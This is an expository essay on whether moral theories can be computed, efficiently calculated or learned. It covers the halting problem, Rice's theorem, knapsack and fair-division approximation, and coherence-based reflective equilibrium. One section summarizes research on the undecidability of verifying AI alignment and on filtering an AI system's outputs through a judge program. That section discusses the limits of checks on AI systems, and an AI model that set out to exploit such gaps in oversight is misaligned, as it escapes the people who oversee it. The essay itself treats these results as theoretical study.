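# Can a moral theory be computed? Computability, tractability and learnability of moral theories

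## What it means for a moral theory to be computable, tractable or learnable

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right, or of which outcomes are better than others. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks acts by the total well-being they produce, while Immanuel Kant's ethics tests the principle behind an act. Computability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which questions an algorithm (a finite list of mechanical instructions) can answer. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory the answers take. Both fields bear on whether a machine, or a patient person with a rulebook, could work out the verdicts of any given moral theory.

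Philosophers took up this question because utilitarianism seemed to require calculations that nobody could finish before having to act. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, took it up because a machine can follow a theory only once someone has turned the theory into a program.

### A theory as a function

One can treat a moral theory as a *verdict function*, a rule that takes a described situation and returns a verdict, such as "permitted" or "forbidden", or a ranking of the options. A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so this doesn't assume that morality has a short formula. Particularists, who deny that general principles capture morality, can still hold that each situation has a correct verdict, and then a verdict function exists. The function leaves out a theory's reasons, so two theories that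 agree about every case have the same verdict function, even if one condemns lying for its effects and the other condemns it as a way of using people.

Some verdict functions are undefined for certain cases, regardless of computing power. Many theories rank acts by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Ethics in Computing* (Hale 2019), an undergraduate thesis in mathematics and philosophy, points to cases where that average does not exist, such as when utility follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean). In those cases, a theory that relies on expected utility gives no verdict.

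A theory's *criterion of rightness* is what makes an act right according to the theory, whether or not anyone can apply it. A *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to choose. Many utilitarians separate the two. They hold that total well-being makes an act right, but that a sensible person keeps promises and tells the truth without calculating well-being, because people who try to calculate it do worse. The criterion determines the verdict function. An agent must be able to carry out the decision procedure, and its outputs may differ from the criterion's. So a proof that no algorithm computes the verdict function counts against using the criterion as a decision procedure, but philosophers dispute whether it also counts against the criterion as a standard of rightness.

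### Five properties a verdict function can have

A verdict function is *explicitly describable* if someone can write down a finite, precise definition that fixes every verdict, even if the definition doesn't help anyone find them. An example is the rule "release a machine only if it would eventually answer every possible request". By contrast, mathematicians can prove that *non-constructible* objects exist, using the axiom of choice (which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them) or a similar principle, but nobody can explicitly describe one.

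A function is *limit computable* if some algorithm makes a series of guesses about each case, changes its guess only finitely often and ends up with the correct one, without signalling that the guess is final. An example is the rule "a machine is acceptable only if it never breaks a promise", applied to machines that run forever and whose programs are available. The algorithm simulates the machine, guesses "acceptable" and switches to "unacceptable" at the first breach, so it changes its guess at most once. However long the simulation runs without a breach, it never confirms that "acceptable" is correct. No algorithm of this kind works for the release rule above, because there are infinitely many requests and the answer to each may take arbitrarily long to arrive.

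A function is *computable* if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, however much time and memory it needs. "Fund the affordable set of projects with the greatest total benefit" is computable, since an algorithm can check every set. A function is *tractable* if the time and memory needed grow moderately with the problem's size n, which by convention means polynomially, as n² or n³ do, rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ. "Give the only dose to the patient in greatest need" is tractable, since an algorithm can find that patient in one pass through the list.

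A tractable function is computable, a computable function is limit computable, and a limit computable function is explicitly describable. Learnability is separate from this chain of implications because it concerns evidence. A function is *learnable* if someone who does not know it can recover it, to a stated accuracy and confidence, from a feasible number of examples. Suppose the right rule is "attempt a rescue when more than some fixed number of people are in danger", and a learner sees cases with their correct verdicts. With a modest number of cases, the learner can estimate the threshold well enough to err on, say, at most 5% of new cases. If instead situations differ in 50 yes-or-no features and the verdicts follow no pattern, even a million examples give the learner no information about the verdicts in other situations. The number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on how rich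 the class of possible rules is.

Whether a theory counts as computable, tractable or learnable depends on how it is formalized. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, made an early attempt to compare whole families of theories. For hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy, then analysed the time needed to check it. Hedonism's condition took less time to check than the other two, which fell into equivalent complexity classes. This result applies only to those three conditions, and a different formalization of deontology, such as a short list of prohibitions, could easily reverse the order.

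### The halting problem

Every uncomputability result in ethics derives, more or less directly, from an argument that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H solved this problem, always stopping with the correct answer. Then a programmer could use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops. Now give D its own text as input. If D stops, then H's answer was "stops", and so D loops. If D loops, then H's answer was "runs forever", and so D stops. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

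A family of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). It is still limit computable, because an algorithm can answer "runs forever" while it runs the program and change that answer if the program stops.

The halting problem also arises for any moral theory whose verdicts depend on what programs eventually do. The rule "Never start a machine that will run forever" is clear, but no algorithm can apply it correctly to every machine, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

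### Finite lists, single questions and the description of cases

For any finite list of cases, the verdict function is computable, however strange the theory, because a program can look up each case's correct verdict in a table. A human being makes finitely many choices in a lifetime, so a table exists that would guide a whole life without a mistake. But we can know that such a table exists without knowing how to work out the verdicts in it.

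A single yes-or-no question is even easier to compute. If it has an answer, either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives it. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician unveiled a proof on 20 November 2026, made with the help of the company's AI model Claude. One of the two programs had been giving the correct answer all along, but until the proof nobody knew which. Likewise, if "Was it wrong to drop the bomb on Hiroshima?" has an answer, one of the two programs gives it, so the question is computable even if nobody can know the answer.

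Uncomputability therefore concerns unlimited families of cases. To argue from the halting problem that no machine can reason morally, one must identify an unlimited family of cases that the machine has to handle and show that the theory's verdicts on those cases encode the halting problem.

A claim that a moral theory is computable also has to specify how cases are described. Suppose the theory prohibits machines that run forever. If each case states whether the machine will stop, the prohibition can be applied by reading the description. If the case gives only the machine's code, the same prohibition is undecidable. Moral philosophers usually describe cases in the first way, for example by stipulating that the trolley will kill the five people on the track. Agents making real decisions get something closer to the code, and have to work out for themselves what will happen.

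The table is impractical because nobody can write down the verdicts for all the situations a person or a machine might meet. In practice, anyone who wants to implement a theory needs a method that handles new cases. An uncomputability proof rules out a method that is right about the whole family, but there may still be methods that are right about large parts of it.

### Checking a program and building one

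Henry Rice generalized Turing's result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than properties of its text, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

To apply the proof to the moral case, let the property be "returns the correct verdict of theory T in every case", and let G be a program that has it. For any program M and input, we can build a new program that runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then runs G on the moral case it was given. The new program has the property if M halts, because it then returns the same verdicts as G, and lacks it if M runs forever, because it never returns a verdict. An algorithm that could check whether any given program has this property would therefore solve the halting problem.

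The proof needs G, a program that follows T perfectly. If T's verdict function were uncomputable, no such program would exist, and checking whether a program follows T would be trivial because the answer would always be no. So Rice's theorem, often cited as proof that machines cannot be made moral, applies here only when some program does follow the theory perfectly. The theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program follows the theory, but it doesn't rule out building a particular program that does and proving that it does.

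Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, develop this for AI systems. They assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and a system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI system whether it always satisfies the judge. But a developer can build infinitely many systems that provably do, by starting from components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. If a system always stops, the developer can more simply run the judge on each output before release and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default.

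They also consider the objection that real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A neural network with a fixed input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could in principle run the judge on each, but there are far too many to check in practice. A computer with one megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and settling a question about a computer generally requires a much larger one. A language model that stops after each reply may also become part of an agent that acts, observes and acts again with no fixed end. The guarantee then no longer holds unless something like a step counter forces the agent to halt.

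The construction is sound, but it moves the difficulty into the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A judge for a moral theory is a program that computes the theory's verdict function. Melo and colleagues also require every input to have at least one acceptable output. A theory that allows genuine dilemmas, where every option is wrong, violates this requirement. A theory that condemns omissions as harshly as acts leaves no obvious default, because doing nothing may be the worst option.

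Other recent work puts the limit in much the same place. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably at once. The result doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", because such a checker is not complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) grants that the hardness results leave open whether a given restricted system is hard to verify. They limit the prospect of a general procedure for open-ended conditions. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to code review, to the verification of aligned behaviour and to automated content moderation, and concludes that guarantees in these areas can never be total. The application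 to content moderation seems strained, because a post is a text of bounded length, not a program whose behaviour someone has to predict, and moderators get posts wrong for other reasons.

### Fifty projects and one budget

Most theories that people want to apply become impractical to compute long before they become uncomputable. Suppose a foundation has a fixed budget and 50 charitable projects to choose from, each with a known cost and benefit, and that the total benefit is the sum of the funded projects' benefits. Its theory, as above, is to fund the affordable set with the greatest total benefit. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem.

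Each of the 50 projects is either included or left out, so there are 2^50 possible sets, about 1.1 × 10^15. A computer that checks a million sets a second would take about 36 years to check them all. With ten more projects, it would take more than 36,000 years.

Knapsack is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of search problems whose solutions are quick to check. Basu and Sabin give the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and seconds to verify. Most experts believe no fast general method exists for solving the problems in NP. If any NP-hard problem had a tractable method, every problem in NP would be tractable, and P would equal NP. Nobody has proved the conjecture that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson puts its probability at 96%, up one point after AI systems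 from Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue in November.

Aaronson's figure had dropped from 97% to 95% earlier in the autumn because of an announcement that matters to anyone who equates "NP-hard" with "exponentially slow". Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard NP-hard problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reported that the hypothesis is false, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. This changed nothing in practice, because a growth rate describes running time only on sufficiently large inputs. Szeider calculated a day later, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071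 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

The 36 years is likewise the time that brute force would take, and a better algorithm is much faster. A program can split the 50 projects into two groups of 25, each with only about 34 million subsets. It sorts the subsets of one group by cost, then finds the best one to combine with each subset of the other group using the remaining money. An ordinary computer can find the exact answer this way in minutes at most. The running time still grows exponentially, since with 100 projects each group has 2^50 subsets.

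For larger problems there is a method that gives up a little accuracy:

1. Discard any project that costs more than the whole budget, and let V be the largest benefit among the rest.
2. Round every benefit down to a multiple of V/5000. Each project now has a whole-number score between 0 and 5,000, so no set scores above 250,000.
3. Go through the projects one at a time, keeping a table that records the cheapest way to reach each possible score.
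4. Choose the highest score whose cheapest set fits the budget.

Filling the table takes about 50 × 250,000 = 12.5 million updates, or 13 seconds at a million a second. Rounding loses less than V/5000 per project, so less than V/100 in total. The best affordable set is worth at least V, because the foundation could fund just the project with benefit V. The chosen set therefore falls short of the best by less than 1%. A proven bound of this kind is called an *approximation guarantee*. For a fixed percentage error, the work grows with the cube of the number of projects, which is polynomial, and halving the permitted error only doubles the work.

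NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast method works for every list of projects, but the lists that foundations actually see may be easier. For example, if all costs are whole thousands of dollars and the budget is $10 million, a method that fills in a table with one column per thousand dollars finds the exact optimum in about 500,000 steps.

These results depend mainly on the moral and empirical assumption that benefits add up. But two vaccination campaigns in the same district may duplicate each other, and a foundation that cares about equality will value a project differently depending on who else gets help. If a set's value can depend on its members in any way, a method that leaves even one affordable set unexamined may miss the best one by any margin. The 1% guarantee and the trick with the two halves then both fail.

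### Four things "approximation" can mean

People who defend an uncomputable or intractable theory often reply that one can approximate it. The reply covers at least four different claims.

The knapsack method finds an option whose value is close to the best, which is useful if total value is almost all that matters in the theory. But the option itself may be quite different from the best one. Suppose the best set of projects saves 1,000 lives, and another saves 995 but leaves out every project in one province. The loss is half a percent by the foundation's criterion. A theory built on rights or duties may have no scale for measuring the shortfall, and under such a theory a forbidden act is not nearly permitted just because it resembles a permitted one.

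Another claim is that a procedure gives *the same verdict as the theory in most cases*. Hale argues that computable procedures can match the verdicts of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics closely enough for practical use, even though a perfect match is impossible. How reassuring this is depends on which cases are counted. A procedure may agree with the theory in 999 cases out of 1,000 because those are easy, everyday cases, and the remaining case may be as serious as deciding whether to start a war.

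Sometimes a calculation *converges with a known error bound*. Suppose a theory adds up well-being over an endless future, scoring each year between 0 and 1 and giving it 90% of the weight of the year before. The years after the first n can contribute at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ, so adding up the first 66 years gives the infinite total to within 0.01. The same formula shows how many more years are needed for greater precision. If the calculated totals for two options differ by more than their combined errors, further calculation cannot change which option ranks higher.

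The weakest claim is that a calculation *converges without a known bound*. For example, the earlier machines that may or may not break a promise could form an endless list in which the kth machine has a weight of 1/2ᵏ. The harm of releasing them all is defined as the total weight of those that ever break a promise. An algorithm can simulate more and more of the machines for longer and longer, adding each machine's weight when it first breaks a promise. The running total rises towards the true harm and never exceeds it. But no algorithm can give a bound on the remaining shortfall that shrinks to zero. If one could, an inspector could wait until the bound fell below 1/2ᵏ. If the kth machine had not broken a promise by then, it never would, and this would solve the halting problem. So if the theory permits release only when the harm is below one half, and the total is 0.49 after a century of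 computing, the verdict so far is "permitted", but nobody can say whether it will last.

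## Dividing goods among people: one finite problem under three theories

Any theory that scores finitely many options by a computable formula is computable, but such theories can differ greatly in how long the calculation takes and in how close a quick method can come to the best answer. Dividing goods among people is a good way to compare them, because several theories of justice amount to different formulas for the same problem.

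Suppose A and B inherit a piano, a painting and a rug, which they can neither split nor sell. A values them at 8, 7 and 5, and B values them at 5, 4 and 2. A person's share is worth the sum of the goods in it. There are eight possible divisions:

| B receives | A's share | B's share | Total | Product | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 20 | 0 | **20** | 0 | 0 |
| piano | 12 | 5 | 17 | **60** | 5 |
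| painting | 13 | 4 | 17 | 52 | 4 |
| rug | 15 | 2 | 17 | 30 | 2 |
| piano, painting | 5 | 9 | 14 | 45 | 5 |
| piano, rug | 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 | **7** |
| painting, rug | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| everything | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian maximizes the total and gives A everything. Someone who puts the worst-off first, in the spirit of John Rawls, maximizes the smaller share and gives B the piano and the rug. The third theory gives B the piano because it maximizes the product of the shares, or equivalently their geometric mean, known as *Nash welfare* after John Nash's work on bargaining.

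One attraction of Nash welfare, noted in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is that the best division doesn't depend on the units in which each person's values are measured. If B's numbers were three times as large, maximising the total would give B everything, but maximising the product would still give B only the piano. So we can use Nash welfare without comparing A's well-being with B's.

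### Why only the total is easy

There are 10^30 ways to divide 30 goods among 10 people. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would take about 32,000 years to check them all.

Maximizing the total takes almost no time. It only requires reading 300 numbers and giving each good to the person who values it most. This works because the total is a sum over goods, and what each good adds depends only on who gets it. The other two formulas can't be split into separate goods like this, since how much the rug adds to the product, or to the smallest share, depends on what everyone already has.

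Both are NP-hard, even for two people who value every good alike. Suppose the values add up to 100. The smaller share can reach 50 only if the goods split into two sets of equal value. The product of the shares, x(100 − x), reaches its maximum of 2,500 only at x = 50, which requires the same split. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums is a standard NP-hard problem, and a fast exact method for either theory would solve it.

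This hardness is mild for two people, because a table like the one for the foundation's 50 projects can be used to find an answer within 1% of the best. But the table has one dimension per person, so with ten people and 100 possible scores each, it has 10^20 entries.

Simplifying the goods or the preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem tractable. *Maximizing $p$-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) proves that maximizing Nash welfare exactly stays NP-hard with only three types of goods and many identical copies of each. According to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), the worst-off version stays NP-hard under lexicographic preferences, where each good matters more than all the lesser ones combined.

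### How close fast methods come

For eight years, the best fast method for Nash welfare guaranteed about 69.2% of the maximum (exactly 1/e^(1/e)). *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, July 2026) raised that fraction by an estimated 10^-80. The gain has no practical value, but it proves that 69.2% is not the limit for fast methods.

In May, Viswanathan proved in *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (2026) that guaranteeing more than about 92.9% is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that even a poor approximate solution to a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard to find. An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a formalization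 in the proof checker Lean. So the 92.9% limit now depends only on P and NP being different.

The figure of 92.9% comes from a construction with a few large goods and many small ones. There are enough large goods for two-thirds of the people, and each is worth more to anyone than all the small goods together. The remaining third get only small goods. Only four people want any given small good, and if all four hold large goods, it is nearly wasted. In some instances, the large goods can be handed out so that this almost never happens. In others, no way of handing them out does noticeably better than chance, which gives large goods to all four with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81. Telling the two kinds of instance apart is NP-hard. In the second kind, the poorer third share only 65/81 of the small goods' value, which lowers the geometric mean over everyone to the cube root of 65/81, or 92.9%.

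Computer scientists call the worst-off version the *Santa Claus problem*, because Santa wants the least fortunate child to do as well as possible. No known fast method guarantees any fixed percentage of the best possible result. A method that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026 guarantees a fraction proportional to 1/√n for n people, so the guarantee is ten times weaker with a hundred times as many people. An older method guarantees roughly 1/m^ε for m goods, where ε can be any fixed positive number, but its running time grows steeply as ε shrinks. Guaranteeing more than half is NP-hard, but no stronger limit is known.

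Part of the difficulty is that the worst-off score depends on a single person. If a method halves one person's share in a group of ten, Nash welfare falls by only 7%, but the worst-off score may fall by half.

The Santa Claus problem is easier when each good has a fixed value and people differ only in which goods they want. *Lift-and-Project Integrality Gaps for Santa Claus* (2024) reports that fast methods can then find a division that gives everyone close to a quarter of the best possible minimum. Boehmer and Huang (2026) prove in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* that a fast algorithm can estimate the best minimum to within a factor of 3.4. However, nobody knows a fast way to find a division that good.

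The estimate comes from a relaxed problem in which each person may hold fractions of several bundles. Every bundle must be worth at least T to its holder, and the fractions of bundles containing any one good can't add up to more than one. An algorithm can quickly find the largest workable T, up to a small error. No real division gives everyone more than this T, and Boehmer and Huang show by a topological argument that some real division gives everyone at least T/3.4. An official could therefore know that a division exists in which everyone gets at least 10 without being able to produce it. Exhaustive search would eventually find it, so the division is constructible in principle.

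The total also becomes hard to maximize when the value of a bundle isn't the sum of the values of its items. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second piano is worth less than the first. Describing one person's values for 30 goods may then take a separate number for each of about a billion bundles, so the main obstacle is finding out what people want. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) collects the guarantees possible when people exchange only a polynomial amount of information.

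If two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, the best guarantee is half the maximum total. In *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations*, MacRury, Neogi and colleagues (2026) give a new version of Uriel Feige's 2006 method for achieving this. It uses people's answers about which bundle they would buy at various prices to draw a tentative bundle for each person, then settles conflicts over goods at random. The conflict rule ensures that each person keeps at least one of two random parts that together cover the tentative bundle and have the same average value. The separate values of the two parts add up to at least the value of the whole bundle, so the part the person keeps is worth at least half of it on average.

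The table shows the known results as of late 2026, with m goods and n people. The entries with square roots leave out constant factors. For the three harder versions of the total, the limits apply to methods that use a polynomial amount of communication. The limits for Nash welfare and the worst-off share assume P ≠ NP.

| Score to maximize | Best guarantee | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total, values add up | 100% | 100% |
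| Total, each extra good adds less the more one has | just over 63.2% | 81.6% |
| Total, bundles never worth more than their parts | 50% | 50% |
| Total, any values | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Nash welfare, values add up | 69.2% | 92.9% |
| Worst-off share, values add up | 1/√n | 50% |

### What a guarantee in value leaves out

In the inheritance, giving B only the piano, only the painting or only the rug reaches 85% of the best total in each case. A utilitarian therefore considers the three divisions equally good, although B's share is 5 with the piano, 4 with the painting and 2 with the rug. But a good score under one theory is no evidence of a good score under another, since the division with the best total scores zero on both of the other formulas.

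The 69.2% guarantee for Nash welfare excludes very little in this example. Giving B only the rug yields a geometric mean of √30, which is 70.7% of the best possible √60, so it passes. Only the two divisions that leave someone with nothing fail. In larger groups the guarantee protects each individual even less. With ten people, a division could still meet the guarantee if one person got 2.5% of what the best division gives them and the other nine shares stayed the same.

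This matters because many people favour Nash welfare for its fairness. The exact maximum is *envy-free up to one good*, which means that if I prefer your share to mine, removing some single good from your share would end my envy. Among rules that maximize some function of people's welfare, maximizing Nash welfare is the only one with this property. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that it remains the only one even if we allow the removal of several goods.

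An approximate maximum may not have this property. If A gets the piano and painting and B gets only the rug, B values A's share at 9 and their own at 2. Without the piano, A's share would still be worth 4 to B, so B would still envy A. This division fails the fairness test that made Nash welfare attractive, even though it meets the best general guarantee for Nash welfare.

A much simpler way to pass the test is for people to take turns choosing their favourite remaining good. When values add up, the result is always envy-free up to one good. If B chooses first, B ends up with the piano and the rug, and if A chooses first, B gets the painting. Taking turns can miss trades that would benefit everyone, but the exact Nash maximum never does. Still, someone who mainly wants to limit envy does better by aiming for that directly than by approximating the product.

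A stricter standard requires envy to disappear when any one good is removed, even the least valued. Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) reports that some collections of goods can't be divided this way. More computing power can't help in those cases, because the theory requires a division that doesn't exist.

Guarantees for the worst-off share are weak, but they protect individuals. A method that guarantees a quarter of the highest achievable minimum gives every person at least that much. A guarantee about the group's total or Nash welfare implies no comparable minimum for each member.

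### Uncertainty, other people and long plans

The inheritance problem assumes that A and B know their values and report them honestly, and that they make a single decision whose results are certain. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics without such simplifications, and finds most of them intractable. The sources of difficulty include causal inference, incomplete observation, strategic behaviour, general rules and, for virtue ethics, learning from experience.

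Uncertainty multiplies the cases to consider. If an outcome depends on 30 yes-or-no factors that influence one another, there are about a billion combinations, and no known shortcut works for every pattern of influence. An agent who can't fully observe the situation must also base each choice on everything observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Some problems of this kind are undecidable if the number of steps has no limit.

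The problem is harder when people have reasons to misreport their values. If the rule is to maximize the total, B can get the piano by claiming to value it at 9. Qiu and colleagues describe a payment scheme, the VCG auction, that removes the incentive to lie and still finds the best total, but it needs an exponential amount of communication. Among practical deterministic schemes that give no one a reason to lie, the best known guarantee is roughly 1/√m of the best total, even for the kind of values where honest reports would allow a guarantee of half.

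Long plans are costly because each step changes what later steps can achieve. A plan with 30 steps and ten options at each step has 10^30 versions, as many as the divisions of 30 goods among 10 people. Felix Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel studied how hard it is to judge whether a given plan is permissible, and found that the answer depends heavily on the theory:

- **Forbidden acts.** A theory that simply prohibits certain kinds of act is cheap to apply, since one can go through the plan action by action.
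- **Doing no harm.** To find out whether the plan caused a harm, one has to ask whether the harm would have been absent if the agent had left out some of the actions. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets to consider. This problem is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as confirming that a search problem in NP has no solution.
- **The best outcome.** A utilitarian has to know whether any other plan would have led to a better result, which means solving the planning problem itself. This is PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

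In Reynolds's earlier comparison, consequentialism and deontology take about the same amount of computation to check. In the results for plans, deontology is easier to check because the deontological theory used there is a list of prohibited acts. A Kantian who asks what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle has to predict the behavior of many people, and loses much of that advantage.

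Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis that extends such results to human morality. The conclusion is too strong if it rests on intractability alone, because a machine can solve small instances perfectly, as with the eight divisions of the inheritance. If the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, the results do rule out a machine that finds the best option in every case, however large, in a reasonable time.

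## Reflective equilibrium as a search for the most coherent set of beliefs

The three theories of division each come with a formula, but most people who think about ethics start without one. They have judgements about particular cases, a few principles they find attractive, and conflicts between the two. *Reflective equilibrium* is a popular method for resolving these conflicts. One looks for principles that account for one's judgements, then gives up some judgements to fit good principles and some principles to fit judgements one can't give up, until principles and judgements support each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and made it famous in ethics.

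According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view is that only *considered judgements* should enter the process. A person makes these when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. Defenders of *wide* reflective equilibrium also include background theories, for example about human psychology.

If beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, then finding justified moral beliefs is an optimization problem. To say how hard the problem is, we first need to define "fit together", and two groups of researchers have defined it quite differently.

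### Beliefs joined by constraints

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, start with a finite set of beliefs, which may be principles or judgements about cases. Two beliefs that support each other have a positive constraint between them, and a person satisfies it by accepting both or rejecting both. Two beliefs that conflict have a negative constraint, and a person satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. The constraint between beliefs i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ. Splitting the beliefs into an accepted set A and a rejected set R earns the score

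W(A, R) = Σ wᵢⱼ (positive constraints with i and j in the same set) + Σ wᵢⱼ (negative constraints with i and j in different sets).

The most coherent split is the one with the highest W. With 100 beliefs there are 2^100 splits to compare, about 1.3 × 10^30.

When some split satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because once one belief is accepted, the constraints determine whether each belief connected to it is accepted or rejected. The problem is hard when some constraints have to go unsatisfied. The proof uses MAX CUT, a standard NP-hard problem in which points, some of them joined by lines, must be divided into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If each point is a belief and each line is a negative constraint of weight 1, a split satisfies exactly the constraints whose lines run between the two groups. A fast method for finding the most coherent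 split would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly. This result confirmed the philosopher Elijah Millgram's 1991 conjecture that coherence is intractable.

Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five algorithms:

1. *Exhaustive search* scores every split. It always finds the best one, but only small networks are within its reach.
2. The *incremental* algorithm takes the beliefs one at a time and puts each where it adds more to the score. The result depends on the order, so a weak hypothesis may get in because it came early.
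3. The *connectionist* algorithm treats beliefs as units in a neural network. Units with a positive constraint between them raise each other's activation, and units with a negative constraint lower it. Once the network settles, the program accepts the active beliefs.
4. The *greedy* algorithm starts from a random split and keeps moving whichever belief raises the score most, until no single move helps.
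5. *Semidefinite programming* first gives each belief a direction in a space of many dimensions, instead of one of two sides. A computer can quickly find directions that make supporting beliefs point the same way, and conflicting beliefs opposite ways, as far as possible. A random cut through the centre of the space then separates the accepted beliefs from the rejected ones.

Semidefinite programming has the best guarantee of the fast methods. On average, it satisfies at least 87.8% of the greatest weight any split could satisfy. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found the method for MAX CUT in 1994, when the best guarantee had been 50% for twenty years. Subhash Khot and three colleagues later showed that no fast method can do better on MAX CUT if the unique games conjecture is true. An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a formalization.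 So 87.8% is also the limit for coherence, provided that P and NP differ.

### When the second-best answer is the opposite of the best

Millgram objected in 2000 that such a guarantee is of little use to someone who wants to know what to believe, because a split that scores nearly as well as the most coherent one may accept and reject quite different beliefs.

A small network of two principles and four judgements about cases shows how bad this can get. The principles conflict, so a negative constraint of weight 10 links them. Each principle has positive constraints of weight 5 with the two judgements it supports and negative constraints of weight 5 with the two it contradicts. Each judgement also has some credibility of its own, which counts towards the score if one accepts the judgement.

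| Belief | Own credibility | Best split | Second-best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never kill one person to save others | 0 | accept | reject |
| A surgeon may not kill a patient to save five others with the organs | 3 | accept | reject |
| A judge may not frame an innocent person to stop a deadly riot | 2 | accept | reject |
| Always do what saves the most lives | 0 | reject | accept |
| A bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one | 3 | reject | accept |
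| An air force may shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a full stadium | 1 | reject | accept |
| **Score** | | **55** | **54** |

Both splits satisfy all nine constraints between the beliefs, which are worth 50 points, and differ only in the credibility they collect. None of the other 62 splits scores more than 48. A split that meets the 87.8% guarantee must score at least 48.3 or so out of 55, so it is either the best answer or its exact opposite. If the greedy algorithm reaches the second-best split, it stops there, because changing any single belief lowers the score. The verdicts also depend on the weights. If the airliner judgement had a credibility of 3 instead of 1, all six verdicts would reverse.

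The foundation with 50 projects cared about benefit itself, but few people want a high coherence score for its own sake. They want to know whether the surgeon may operate, and the set of beliefs that scores 54 out of 55 gives the wrong answer.

Without the credibility column, the two splits would tie. This happens in every network of this kind, because swapping the accepted and rejected sets satisfies the same constraints. Van Rooij and Wright point out in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* that a person would then be as justified in believing any statement as in disbelieving it. To avoid this, Thagard and Verbeurgt favour some beliefs from the start without guaranteeing their acceptance, as the credibility column does. In science, the favoured beliefs are reports of observations and experiments.

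Thagard's work contains two answers to the worry about near-optimal splits, and the first is experimental. When Thagard and Verbeurgt ran the connectionist, greedy and semidefinite algorithms on existing models of explanation and decision, the three gave the same results except where splits tied. This agreement between such different methods is decent evidence that those networks had one clearly best split. But many of the models came from the history of science, where one theory often explains far more than its rival, as Copernicus's astronomy did. Long-standing moral disputes are more likely to have several near-optimal splits, like the example in the table.

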